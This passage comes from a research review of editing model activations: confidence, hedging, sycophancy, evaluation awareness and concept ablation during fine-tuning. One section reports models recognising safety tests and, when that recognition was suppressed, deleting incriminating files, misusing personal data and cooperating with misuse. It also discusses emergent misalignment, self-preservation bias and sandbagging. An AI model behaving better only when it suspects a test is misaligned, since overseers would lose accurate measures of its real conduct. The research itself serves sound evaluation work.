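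A mediation analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the four answers, and another 26.2% to a change in how the answer probability related to abstention. The larger figure partly follows from the design. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was most probable, and the shift measures the change in the margin between abstaining and answering. The steering vector also comes from this margin, so it may include a general push toward the fifth option. The experiment shows that a direction in Gemma's activations controls abstention. But this steering, like other steering, leaves the differences between questions in place, so it doesn't remove confidence.

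Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also conclude that a model's reported confidence and its answer probability are both partial readouts of a richer internal representation. At the last token before the answer, linear probes on the activations explained up to 39% of the variance in reported confidence and 58% of the variance in answer probability. Each measure left unexplained much of the variance that the probes explained in the other, and adding the other measure as an input barely improved the probes. However, probes for correctness were no better than answer probability at identifying correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.62.

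### Where a model stores the confidence it reports

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how a model produces the confidence it reports. They gave Gemma 3 27B a question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to rate how likely the answer was to be correct. The model might work out the rating when it reaches the request, or it might form an estimate as it finishes the answer and retrieve that estimate later.

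The evidence favours retrieval. Steering at the first token after the answer, a line break, changed the rating most in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the last token of the prompt changed it most in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. Replacing the line break's activation on a high-confidence question with one from a low-confidence question lowered the rating. The activation at the line break cannot depend on the request for a rating, because the request comes later and a token in these models can use information only from earlier tokens.

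Two of their experiments removed information. In one, they replaced the activation at the line break, one layer at a time, with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. This only partly disrupted the ratings. In the other, they blocked attention from the last token to the line break across 12 consecutive layers. With a short prompt, this changed up to 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control that blocked the neighbouring token instead. With a longer prompt, it had no more effect than the control, probably because the estimate also travelled through the more than 100 tokens in between. Researchers who block one path therefore need to check for others.

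The stored estimate differs from the answer probability. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions at the last token before the answer did not change the ratings, although steering there changed abstention in the study by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues. The two studies used different prompts, but their different results make it doubtful that a single internal estimate at one position determines both the ratings and abstention.

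In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions, rate their confidence, and then decide whether to show each answer to a user or abstain. The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For the four models that did not write out their reasoning, Kumaran also subtracted the part of the rating predictable from the answer probability. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

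### Removing confidence everywhere or on one path

Suppose a model has 100 questions to answer. For 60 of them, it internally estimates a 0.9 chance of being right, and it would get 54 right. For the other 40, it estimates a 0.3 chance, and it would get 12 right. The model abstains when its estimate is below 0.5 and adds the word "definitely" when it is above 0.8. An engineer wants to stop the model's confidence from affecting its wording.

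One option is to replace the estimate with its average, 0.66, for every question and everywhere the model later uses it. The other is to replace it only in the part of the computation that chooses the wording.

| Edit | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Answers with "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Estimate fixed everywhere | 100 | 66 | 34 | 0 |
| Estimate fixed for wording only | 60 | 54 | 6 | 0 |

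Both edits remove "definitely", but holding the confidence estimate constant everywhere also raises the number of wrong answers from 6 to 34. Changing the constant would not help, because the model would still either answer every question or abstain on all of them. Blocking only the path from the estimate to the wording is the kind of edit Pearl describes for the drug and its side effect.

Real models are much worse than this one at separating right answers from wrong ones, so their accuracy suffers less when they abstain less often. When steering raised the share of questions Gemma answered from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on the answered questions fell by only 5.5 points.

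#### Can the paths be separated?

If a model decides whether to answer before it reports its confidence, an edit applied only to later tokens can change the report without changing the decision. Limiting the edit to later tokens does not help when the model chooses whether to abstain after answering, as in Kumaran's experiments. In Gemma 4 31B, a linear probe on the activations just after the answer, before the prompt had mentioned abstaining, predicted that later choice with an AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC for correctness was 0.66.

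One could also try to edit only the direction for reported confidence. Kumaran computed one vector for reported confidence and another for answer probability in Gemma 4, then removed the component they shared from each. Steering along either remainder still changed how often the model abstained. Deleting the direction for reported confidence could therefore affect abstention even if the answer probability stayed intact. In Gemma 3, the two vectors were so similar (cosine similarity about 0.80) that Kumaran did not attempt the separation.

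Abstention also depends on particular components, and an edit to the wording would have to leave them undisturbed. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, searched ten models for the attention heads and MLPs that most affect the choice between answering and abstaining. These made up a median of 5.2% of the heads and MLPs. The components that favour abstaining tend to come in later layers than those that favour answering, and they often fail to reverse the choice. On average, the models favoured answering over abstaining on 27% of questions that had no answer or too little information. Amplifying the components that favour answering nearly eliminated unnecessary abstention, but amplifying those that favour abstaining, even a thousandfold, left most of the unsupported answers in place.

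The model also uses the estimate stored after the answer to detect errors. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found that activations at the line break predict whether a model will detect an error in its answer and whether it can correct it. When they corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the signal at the line break recovered error detection. Erasing this signal for all purposes could therefore make a model worse at checking its own work.

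### Experiments that remove confidence or its expression

#### Reported confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tried to correct inflated confidence ratings in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the prompt with the correct one. They used the cases where this sharply lowered the rating to find the ten attention heads and MLPs that contributed most to the original high rating.

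They then edited these ten components at the token where the model produces its rating. Mean ablation replaced each component's output with its average over the prompts with substituted answers. Steering subtracted a multiple of the average difference in output between the original and substituted prompts. The table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

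| Model and questions | No edit | Mean ablation | Best steering strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |

Removal worked extremely well in one case and hardly at all in two others, while steering was more reliable. But a low calibration error alone does not make confidence ratings useful. A model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence has a calibration error of zero, yet its ratings can't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), also reflects how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. For Llama on PopQA,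 mean ablation gave a Brier score of 0.161. Steering at one strength gave a better score of 0.146, despite a higher calibration error (0.063). Ablation apparently removed useful differences in confidence between answers along with the overconfidence.

The ablation value was also low rather than neutral, because it came from prompts where the substituted answer had reduced the model's confidence. On PopQA, substituting a plausible wrong answer reduced Qwen's preference for high ratings almost as much as substituting the correct one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components respond to the model's own answer largely regardless of whether it is correct.

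Their edit applies only while the model rates an answer it has already given. It cannot change an earlier decision to answer, so it does act on only one path. However, a simpler correction, Platt scaling, had lower errors than either edit in all four combinations they compared, ranging from 0.008 to 0.036. Platt scaling adjusts the reported number using a formula fitted to labelled answers.

#### Hedging

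Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, removed hedging from Qwen3-4B. The model read short stories, such as one about a pencil in one of three boxes. The right answer was that the pencil "is" in a box if the story ruled out the other two, and that it "might" be there if the story ruled out only one of them.

The researchers looked for features that were more active in uncertain stories and pushed the model toward words such as "might". The features came from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but reproduce the output of an MLP. On stories where the model had correctly hedged, suppressing the top 20 features reduced hedging from 99% to 0%, while suppressing random features made no difference. Suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features left confident answers unchanged, so the model seems to use assertive wording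 unless the uncertainty features override it.

The same 20 features also affect abstention. In a version of the task where the right response to an uncertain story was "I don't know", the model wrongly gave a definite answer 82 times, and tripling the features' values corrected 30 of these errors. Deleting the features to get rid of "might" would therefore probably lose some useful abstention, although this test only amplified them. Tripling their values had almost no effect on numeric ratings, moving just 1 of 241 overconfident ratings below the maximum of 5.

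#### The internal signal for correctness

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, come closest to erasing an internal estimate. They trained probes on 11 models to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97, and erasing the signal with R-LACE reduced detection to chance. This shows only that the probes depend on the erased subspace, although Cho and colleagues take it as broader evidence that the subspace is necessary. Their evidence about behaviour comes from steering, which changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points in Qwen2-7B.

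The signal is called confidence, but the labels record whether an answer is correct. In Gemma 4, Kumaran found that the directions for correctness and for the later decision to abstain were almost at right angles (cosine similarity −0.01). Erasing the correctness signal might therefore leave intact much of the signal that leads the model to abstain.

#### Assertiveness in text

In *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, Tsujimura and Tagade (2025) removed parts of a related variable, the assertiveness of a text that the model reads. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to predict human assertiveness ratings for 645 texts, such as comments and arguments. The model's representations of low- and high-assertiveness texts differed most in layers 5 and 6. In those layers, the 25 most assertive texts formed two clusters, which the researchers labelled "emotional"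 and "logical" with the help of ChatGPT summaries.

They then removed a vector for each cluster from the activations and measured the change in prediction error. Removing the emotional vector made predictions worse for emotional texts and for texts with low assertiveness. Removing the logical vector mainly affected predictions for logical texts. Removing assertiveness may therefore require removing more than one direction, and some directions may have more side effects than others. The split into two parts is tentative because the experiment used only 25 highly assertive texts and one small model. The experiment measured how accurately the model rated other people's writing, so it does not show that removing either vector would make the model's own answers less assertive.

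## Removing the user's opinion and the suspicion of being tested

Race, length and tone are properties of the person or text a model is judging. A model's activations can also carry information about its own situation, such as what the user believes or whether the prompt comes from a safety test. Researchers have suppressed the influence of the user's opinion to get more correct answers, and the representation of being tested to find out whether the model would behave worse outside a test.

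### Cues that change a correct answer

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. It is one of several biases in which an irrelevant cue in the prompt changes an answer that the model would otherwise get right. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies seven such cues in multiple-choice questions. In one, the user names the option they favour. Others include a true but irrelevant fact, a misleading argument, worked examples with wrong answers, and an invented earlier turn in which the model appears to have chosen a wrong option.

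The experiment covered five instruction-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which answered with a single letter and no written reasoning:

1. Ask each question with and without the cue. Keep the questions where the model is right without the cue and the cue points to a wrong option.
2. Call an answer "flipped" if the cue changes it to that wrong option, and "resisted" if it stays correct.
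3. Take the activations at the last token of the prompts with cues. Subtract the mean for resisted answers from the mean for flipped ones to get a direction d for each kind of cue.
4. On a dataset left out of step 3, subtract αd from the last token's activations in every layer, where α sets the strength.

Both groups of prompts contain the cue, so d separates the cases where the model followed the cue from those where it didn't, and does not represent the user's opinion itself. On the held-out datasets, positions along d predicted which answers would flip, with an average AUROC between 0.69 (Mistral) and 0.82 (Qwen).

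For each model, the researchers chose the strength that corrected the most flipped answers while keeping at least 90% of resisted answers correct. The last two columns of the table are rough counts, calculated by multiplying these rates by each model's total number of flipped or resisted answers.

| Model | Flipped answers corrected | Resisted answers kept | Errors corrected (approx.) | Correct answers lost (approx.) |
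|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.1% | 94.8% | 740 | 620 |
| OLMo | 15.7% | 92.8% | 1,120 | 280 |
| Gemma | 14.6% | 97.7% | 760 | 260 |
| Mistral | 13.2% | 90.4% | 740 | 540 |
| Llama | 7.4% | 96.4% | 440 | 240 |

Qwen had the highest correction rate but gained only about 120 correct answers overall, because it had resisted the cue three times as often as it had followed it.

The edit also causes some errors when there is no cue. On the same questions without cues, the edited models were right 94% to 98% of the time. The unedited models would score 100%, because the researchers kept only questions that those models had answered correctly. The edit could therefore cause more errors than it corrects where misleading cues are rare. Gupta and colleagues suggest switching it on only when a detector finds a cue.

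### Why a clear effect corrects few errors

The direction d clearly affects the answers. In Llama, subtracting it corrected 31 times as many flipped answers as subtracting a random direction. That is still a small share of the flipped answers, because the random direction corrected only about 0.2% of them.

An edit can influence every answer but correct few of them. Suppose the cue's option beats the correct one by 0.5, 2, 3 and 5 points on four questions, and the edit lowers each lead by 1 point. All four leads shrink, but only the first answer changes. Lowering the leads by 4 points would correct three answers, but an edit that strong also disturbs answers that were right. Llama shows this trade-off. At five times the chosen strength, the edit corrected about 29% of flipped answers instead of 7.4%, but it must have lost more than a tenth of the resisted ones, because otherwise the researchers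 would have chosen that strength.

Subtracting d can also change an answer from the cue's option to another wrong one. Over a range of strengths, it lowered the rate at which models chose the cue's option by up to 42 percentage points, much more than the share of errors it corrected at the chosen strengths.

Finally, the edit leaves the cue in the activations at earlier tokens, and attention in later layers can copy it back to the last token. The best place to intervene may be a few attention heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compared steering in the residual stream, the MLPs and the attention heads. According to a summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), probes could detect sycophancy in all three, but steering worked only in a few middle-layer heads. The latter paper looked for a direction that controls whether a model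 gives in when a user pushes back, and found no usable one in either of the models it tested.

### Using one bias's direction on another

Gupta and colleagues also tried to correct each bias with the direction for a different bias. This table gives the share of flipped answers that were corrected, at the strength that corrected the most answers.

| Direction subtracted | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
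| The bias's own | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Another bias's | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| Random | 0.8% | 4.4% |

Much of the effect carried over, although each bias's own direction worked best. The angle between directions predicted this transfer poorly. Directions for different biases had an average cosine similarity of only 0.07 in Llama, compared with 0.34 in Qwen, yet transfer was at least as good in Llama. Even the directions for a user's suggestion and an invented earlier answer pointed partly opposite ways in Llama (cosine −0.25), although both cues tie the model to a stated option. The results may not extend to models that reason in writing, because in a pilot with written reasoning the directions were much weaker and largely unrelated to the original ones.

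An edit that suppresses several kinds of agreement could also suppress agreement with users who are right, as happened when Fein and colleagues deleted a direction from reward models. Models that write text may separate sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement better. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) steered three such models and increased sycophantic agreement without affecting genuine agreement or flattery. This shows that the behaviours can be changed separately, but not that removing sycophantic agreement would leave the other two unaffected.

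A fall in sycophancy also doesn't prove that an edit acted on the user's opinion. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with existing vectors for roles such as "Skeptic" and "Judge", which weren't built to address sycophancy. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports that the vectors for doubt and scrutiny achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction from a purpose-built vector, without lowering accuracy when the user was right. So a model that is more sceptical in general can look like one that ignores the user's opinion.

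Multiple-choice tests can also mislead when steering changes a model's preference for a letter regardless of which answer it labels. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), steering SmolLM3-3B shifted its preference between A and B similarly on every question, whichever letter was the sycophantic answer. Gupta and colleagues partly checked for this problem by balancing the letters before computing their directions, which changed the average AUROC by at most 0.041.

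### How recognising a test distorts it

Many safety evaluations place a model in a staged situation, such as one where it could delete evidence of misconduct, and measure how often it acts harmfully. Developers use this rate to predict how the model will behave in real use. Suppose a model takes the harmful action in 5% of the situations it does not recognise as tests, and in none of the situations it does recognise as tests. If it recognises 80% of the staged situations and never mistakes a real one for a test, the evaluation will measure a rate of 1%, while the rate in real use will be 5%.

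Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It is verbalised if the model writes that it may be in a test, and unverbalised if the awareness shows only in the model's activations. According to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic withheld full results on one set of scenarios for its model Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often wrote that it was in a test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalised evaluation awareness significantly more than earlier models.

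Asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't solve the problem because, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, the question itself suggests a test. Researchers therefore look in the activations for the representation of being tested, steer the model away from it, and repeat the evaluation. The edit is for measurement, and nobody intends to release the edited model.

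### Suppressing the representation of a test

Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tried this on a model whose behaviour outside tests they knew, because they had trained it to add type hints (optional labels for kinds of data) to Python code more often in evaluations than in deployment. They then steered it with a vector computed from the model before this training, so the vector could not have encoded the habit itself. The steered model wrote code in evaluations as it did in deployment. However, the habit was harmless and artificial, and a real difference in behaviour may be harder to suppress.

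With commercial models, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), a report on pre-release tests, describes an early attempt to remove the model's suspicion of being tested. Some of the vectors came from sparse autoencoder features, and others from pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary situation. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model took a harmful action. Claude Sonnet 4 is the previous model, unedited.

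| Evaluation | Unedited model mentions a test | Harmful actions, unedited | Harmful actions, suppressed | Harmful actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 staged temptations | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Framing someone for financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

As a control, Anthropic steered the model along ten random features on the first evaluation. This produced no harmful actions and a smaller fall in verbalised awareness, so disruption alone is unlikely to explain the increase in harmful actions. But the random features had the same length as the other features, not the vectors from prompt pairs. The 8% to 9% rate is also the highest from many vectors, and most gave between 0% and 5%.

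An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive, and with some vectors it took harmful actions more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably explains some of the model's improvement during training, but not all of it.

In two later system cards, Anthropic used controls more similar in form to the vectors under test. It made these random vectors from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving. It set the steering strength at 10% of the activations' typical length, which was about the highest strength at which garbled outputs remained negligible.

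In Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic found that one of four vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, in which another model converses with the model under test. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. Rates of blackmail, sabotage and framing stayed near zero with every vector. Accuracy on biology questions didn't change, so there was no sign that the model had been hiding its abilities.

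The results for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) were similar, though Anthropic tested an early version of the model. All three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, but the rate stayed below that of the unedited Claude Opus 4.6. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

### Whether the edited model shows what the unedited one would do

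Anthropic gives two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 results. One is that the model would cooperate with misuse more often in real use than it does in evaluations. The other is that the model recognises misuse partly by considering whether a situation is a test, and that doing so would also protect it in real use.

If the second reading is right, the experiment could be misleading. Suppose a model refuses a request when two internal scores, one for harmfulness and one for how artificial the situation looks, add up to more than 4. A harmful request scores 3.5 for harmfulness. Artificiality is 2 in a test and 1 in a real attempt at misuse, because people who misuse models also invent stories. The unedited model refuses both times, with totals of 5.5 and 4.5. If the edit pushes artificiality down to 0, the model complies, which wrongly suggests that it would comply in real use. To give the right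 answer, the edit would have to set artificiality to 1, its value in real use. Applying the same edit to genuine conversations could reveal overshooting, because a correct edit should change almost nothing there.

The edit can also damage the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the edited Claude Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files without discussing the deletion, whereas the unedited model rarely takes harmful actions without discussing them. Anthropic suggests that steering might have weakened the model's reasoning. That can't explain every case, because in another scenario the edited model wrote that using certain personal data would violate the stated policy, and then used the data anyway.

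Incomplete suppression causes the opposite error, an underestimate of harmful behaviour. In the blackmail scenarios, steering nearly eliminated Opus 4.6's written remarks about being tested. Anthropic then used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, on 50 tokens from each transcript. Its descriptions mentioned evaluation less often after steering, but still fairly often. Remaining awareness of being tested might therefore partly explain the low rate of blackmail, although the oracle's descriptions can be wrong.

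In open models too, written remarks are a poor measure of what the activations contain. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a direction that distinguished evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations in six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But a prompt's position along this direction hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test: the correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four models it was weaker than for random directions. In three of the four models tested with steering, pushing the activations toward "evaluation" increased such remarks, but pushing them away did not reliably reduce the remarks, which were already rare.

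The same asymmetry appears in a measure of behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to be less or more aware of being evaluated. Suppressing this awareness barely changed the model's rate of self-preservation bias, while inducing it lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. So awareness can improve this model's behaviour, but it apparently wasn't doing so in the original test. There may have been little awareness to suppress, since only 0.8% of the unedited outputs contained words suggesting it.

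Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes transcripts in which the model took an unauthorised action while a tool that translates activations into text indicated that it was treating the setting as fake. If a model acts harmfully because it treats the setting as fake, suppressing that representation could make it behave better in the test, which would mean the original evaluation overstated the danger.

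The two variables may also be connected. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20B along features for sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering along features for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal. Suppressing evaluation awareness could therefore change how readily a model goes along with users, which might look like increased cooperation with misuse. Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy scores stayed near zero whichever vector Anthropic suppressed, which is some evidence against this explanation.

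## Removing a variable during training

Most of the edits described so far change the activations of a finished model. One can instead remove a variable during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset. The model then has to learn the task without the variable, and in most versions its activations don't need editing afterwards. This has kept models from learning unwanted behaviour from their training data, but the behaviour can return with more training.

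### What the model learns without the variable

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions. Every accepted applicant was qualified and came from group A, and every rejected applicant was unqualified and came from group B. The model's score is w₁ × fit + w₂ × group, where fit is 1 for qualified applicants, group is 1 for group A, and each is otherwise 0. Both weights start at zero. The two variables always match in the data, so training raises both weights to 0.5, and a qualified applicant from group B scores only 0.5.

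If the company sets the group variable to zero during training, w₂ has no effect on the score and stays at zero, while w₁ rises to 1. When the company restores the variable, the score depends only on fit. But if w₂ had started at 0.3, it would still be 0.3, and group A would keep its advantage. Ablation during training can stop a model from learning to use a variable, but it doesn't undo what the model has already learned.

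### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) developed this idea for language models in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. Their method, CAFT, has three steps:

1. Find directions for the unwanted concept. One version uses principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and another uses sparse autoencoder features. A person inspects the candidates and chooses which to remove.
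2. Fine-tune the model while replacing each activation h in the residual stream with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions. The projection applies both when the model computes its output and when training computes the gradients.
3. Remove the projection and use the model normally.

One test concerned emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write code with hidden security flaws also made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, for example about ethics or personal advice. This did not happen when the training data presented the same code as educational, so the unwanted variable seems to be the apparent malice behind the code. The aim is to teach the model to write insecure code without that malice.

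*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares CAFT with ordinary fine-tuning and with the paper's own method, GRASP, on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The last column shows how often the model wrote insecure code on test prompts. Before fine-tuning, it did so 39.9% of the time.

| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
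|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With principal components, CAFT cut the rate of misaligned answers to an eighth of the rate after ordinary fine-tuning, while keeping 83% of the improvement on the task. Both rates exclude incoherent answers, which makes a large difference. Without that exclusion, the rate after ordinary fine-tuning was 59.1%.

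*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) puts CAFT's reduction at about tenfold in the two models tested, but notes that the method requires training autoencoders for each model and having people interpret their features. The paper favours stopping training early, which requires no access to activations.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested CAFT on multiple-choice questions with spurious cues, including gender. These questions resemble the hiring example because the model can learn to answer them without the cue.

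#### Blocking changes to the weights

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that a model may already use the ablated variable for legitimate purposes, so removing it from the activations can harm the task. GRASP instead limits how the weights can change:

1. Fine-tune the model normally. For each weight matrix, find the strongest single pattern in the change, uvᵀ, where v is a direction in the matrix's input and u a direction in its output.
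2. Discard the changes and start again. At every step, replace the gradient g with g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ, which deletes the part that would strengthen the same pattern.

The model can still use the variable as it did before. GRASP needs no labels, but it assumes that the strongest pattern represents the unwanted variable. If a single pattern captured most of the task, GRASP could block the task instead.

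In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, it rose only to 0.397. Ablating activations during training, using directions from GRASP's first step, prevented only about a tenth of the rise, and the probability reached 0.459. Nobody had inspected and chosen these directions, so the result doesn't show how well CAFT itself would have done.

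#### Comparing ablation in training and at run time

In *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025), small models trained on insecure code labelled "DO NOT USE" went on to write such code. Setting four autoencoder features to zero at run time left the rate of insecure code at 88%, while fine-tuning with those features set to zero reduced it to 0%. However, the paper doesn't describe a comparison run with the same fine-tuning and the features left on, so the extra training alone might explain the improvement.

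The ablation can also stay in place after training. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) did this with models that predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient will die within 30 days. A language model labelled autoencoder features as clinically relevant or as artefacts, such as templates and separators. Mu and Chen subtracted the artefact features at one layer and trained only the layers after it. The subtraction remains in the deployed model, so the later layers never receive the artefact features, even if the original model relied on them. Mu and Chen report better predictions than with ordinary fine-tuning.

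### Earlier methods based on causal models

#### CausaLM

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, trained BERT to stop encoding a concept so that they could measure the concept's effect. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives low scores to articles about a certain politician. The cause could be the politician's name or the adjectives in those articles. Deleting the adjectives without changing anything else in the text would be difficult, so Feder and colleagues changed BERT's representation of the text instead.

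Feder and colleagues added a training stage before BERT learned the classification task, using adversarial erasure to remove a chosen concept while training BERT to keep representing related concepts. They estimated the concept's effect on a sentiment classifier by measuring how the classifier's output changed when it used the new representation. They applied the method to adjectives, topics, gender and race, and suggested using the new representations to reduce bias. But as with other adversarial erasure, a newly trained classifier may still recover the concept.

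#### Interchange intervention training

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced interchange intervention training. The researcher chooses where in the network each variable of a causal model should be, and training changes the weights so that the variable is represented there. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead searches for a variable in a network whose weights are fixed.

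At each step, the researcher swaps the chosen part of the activations between two inputs, as in DAS, and training minimises

total loss = task loss + λ × interchange loss,

where the interchange loss measures how far the network's output after the swap is from the causal model's. If this loss is zero for all pairs of inputs, the causal model correctly describes how the network computes its answer at that level of detail.

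The method can also add a variable's effect. Zur used it to make an image-and-text model's scores depend on whether a text was a caption, which supplements an image, or a description, which replaces the image for someone who can't see it.

Training with the interchange loss can also weaken an unwanted connection, such as the one from tone to output in the fact-checking example, if the causal model leaves that connection out. For example, the target could be "The sky is maybe red?" and the source "The sky is surely red!" The correct output is still "false" after the part assigned to tone is swapped. If the network answers "true", the interchange loss rises, and training weakens the connection between tone and output.

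However, the network could pass this test by carrying tone in another part of its activations. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes a version that swaps a layer's entire activation between inputs that differ only in irrelevant variables. If each layer depends only on the one before, the network then gives exactly the output it would give for the input that supplied the activation. The method therefore amounts to training the network to give the same answer to both inputs in a counterfactual pair. For the pairs used in training, this stops the irrelevant variables from affecting the answer through any part of the activations, but the method requires such pairs. To reduce the effect of gender, Zur instead used DAS and edited activations at run time.

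### Steering toward the unwanted trait

Preventative steering, from *Persona Vectors* by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), adds a vector for the unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. If all the answers in the training data flatter the user, the vector already makes the model produce flattery, so changing the weights to produce it reduces the loss less. Ablation does the opposite by removing the flattery direction. Because the training answers still contain flattery, the model can then reduce its loss by learning another way to produce it.

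This suggests that steering is better suited to a trait that appears throughout the training data, while ablation is better suited to a cue that the task doesn't require. In the hiring example, adding the same vector for every applicant would leave the difference between the groups unchanged, so the model could still learn to use that difference.

An instruction in the training prompt can account for such a difference. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on reviews in which all those that mentioned ambiance had high ratings. During training, the prompt asked the model to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance. The test reviews had the opposite correlation. Describing the actual cue in the training prompt worked much better than describing a different one, such as food or shoe size.

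*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods in nine experiments. In each, the model was meant to learn one trait, such as answering in French, without learning another, such as sycophancy or emergent misalignment. On average, preventative steering gave a better trade-off between the two than CAFT, although the uncertainty was large. In three of the experiments, instructions could not reliably produce the unwanted trait. Preventative steering succeeded in two of these three, while CAFT did only slightly better than inoculation prompting, which was one of the weakest methods in them.

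Riché and colleagues' own method replaces the vector with an adapter, a small set of added weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attach the adapter during fine-tuning, keep its weights fixed, and remove it afterward. This method suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly than preventative steering, but the model also learned less of the wanted trait. Fine-tuning with a random adapter of the same size gave about the same result as ordinary fine-tuning, so the effect depends on what the adapter has learned.

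Preventative steering often leaves much of the trait in place. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait's score to between 89% and 100%. The table gives the scores after fine-tuning with the strongest steering.

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
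|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

In Llama, steering toward hallucination barely reduced hallucination, but it lowered the success rate of harmful requests on one test from 61% to 22%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and steering counteracted much of that. Steering toward sycophancy instead raised the success rate of harmful requests in Llama, from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single training run.

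### Learning the variable in another form

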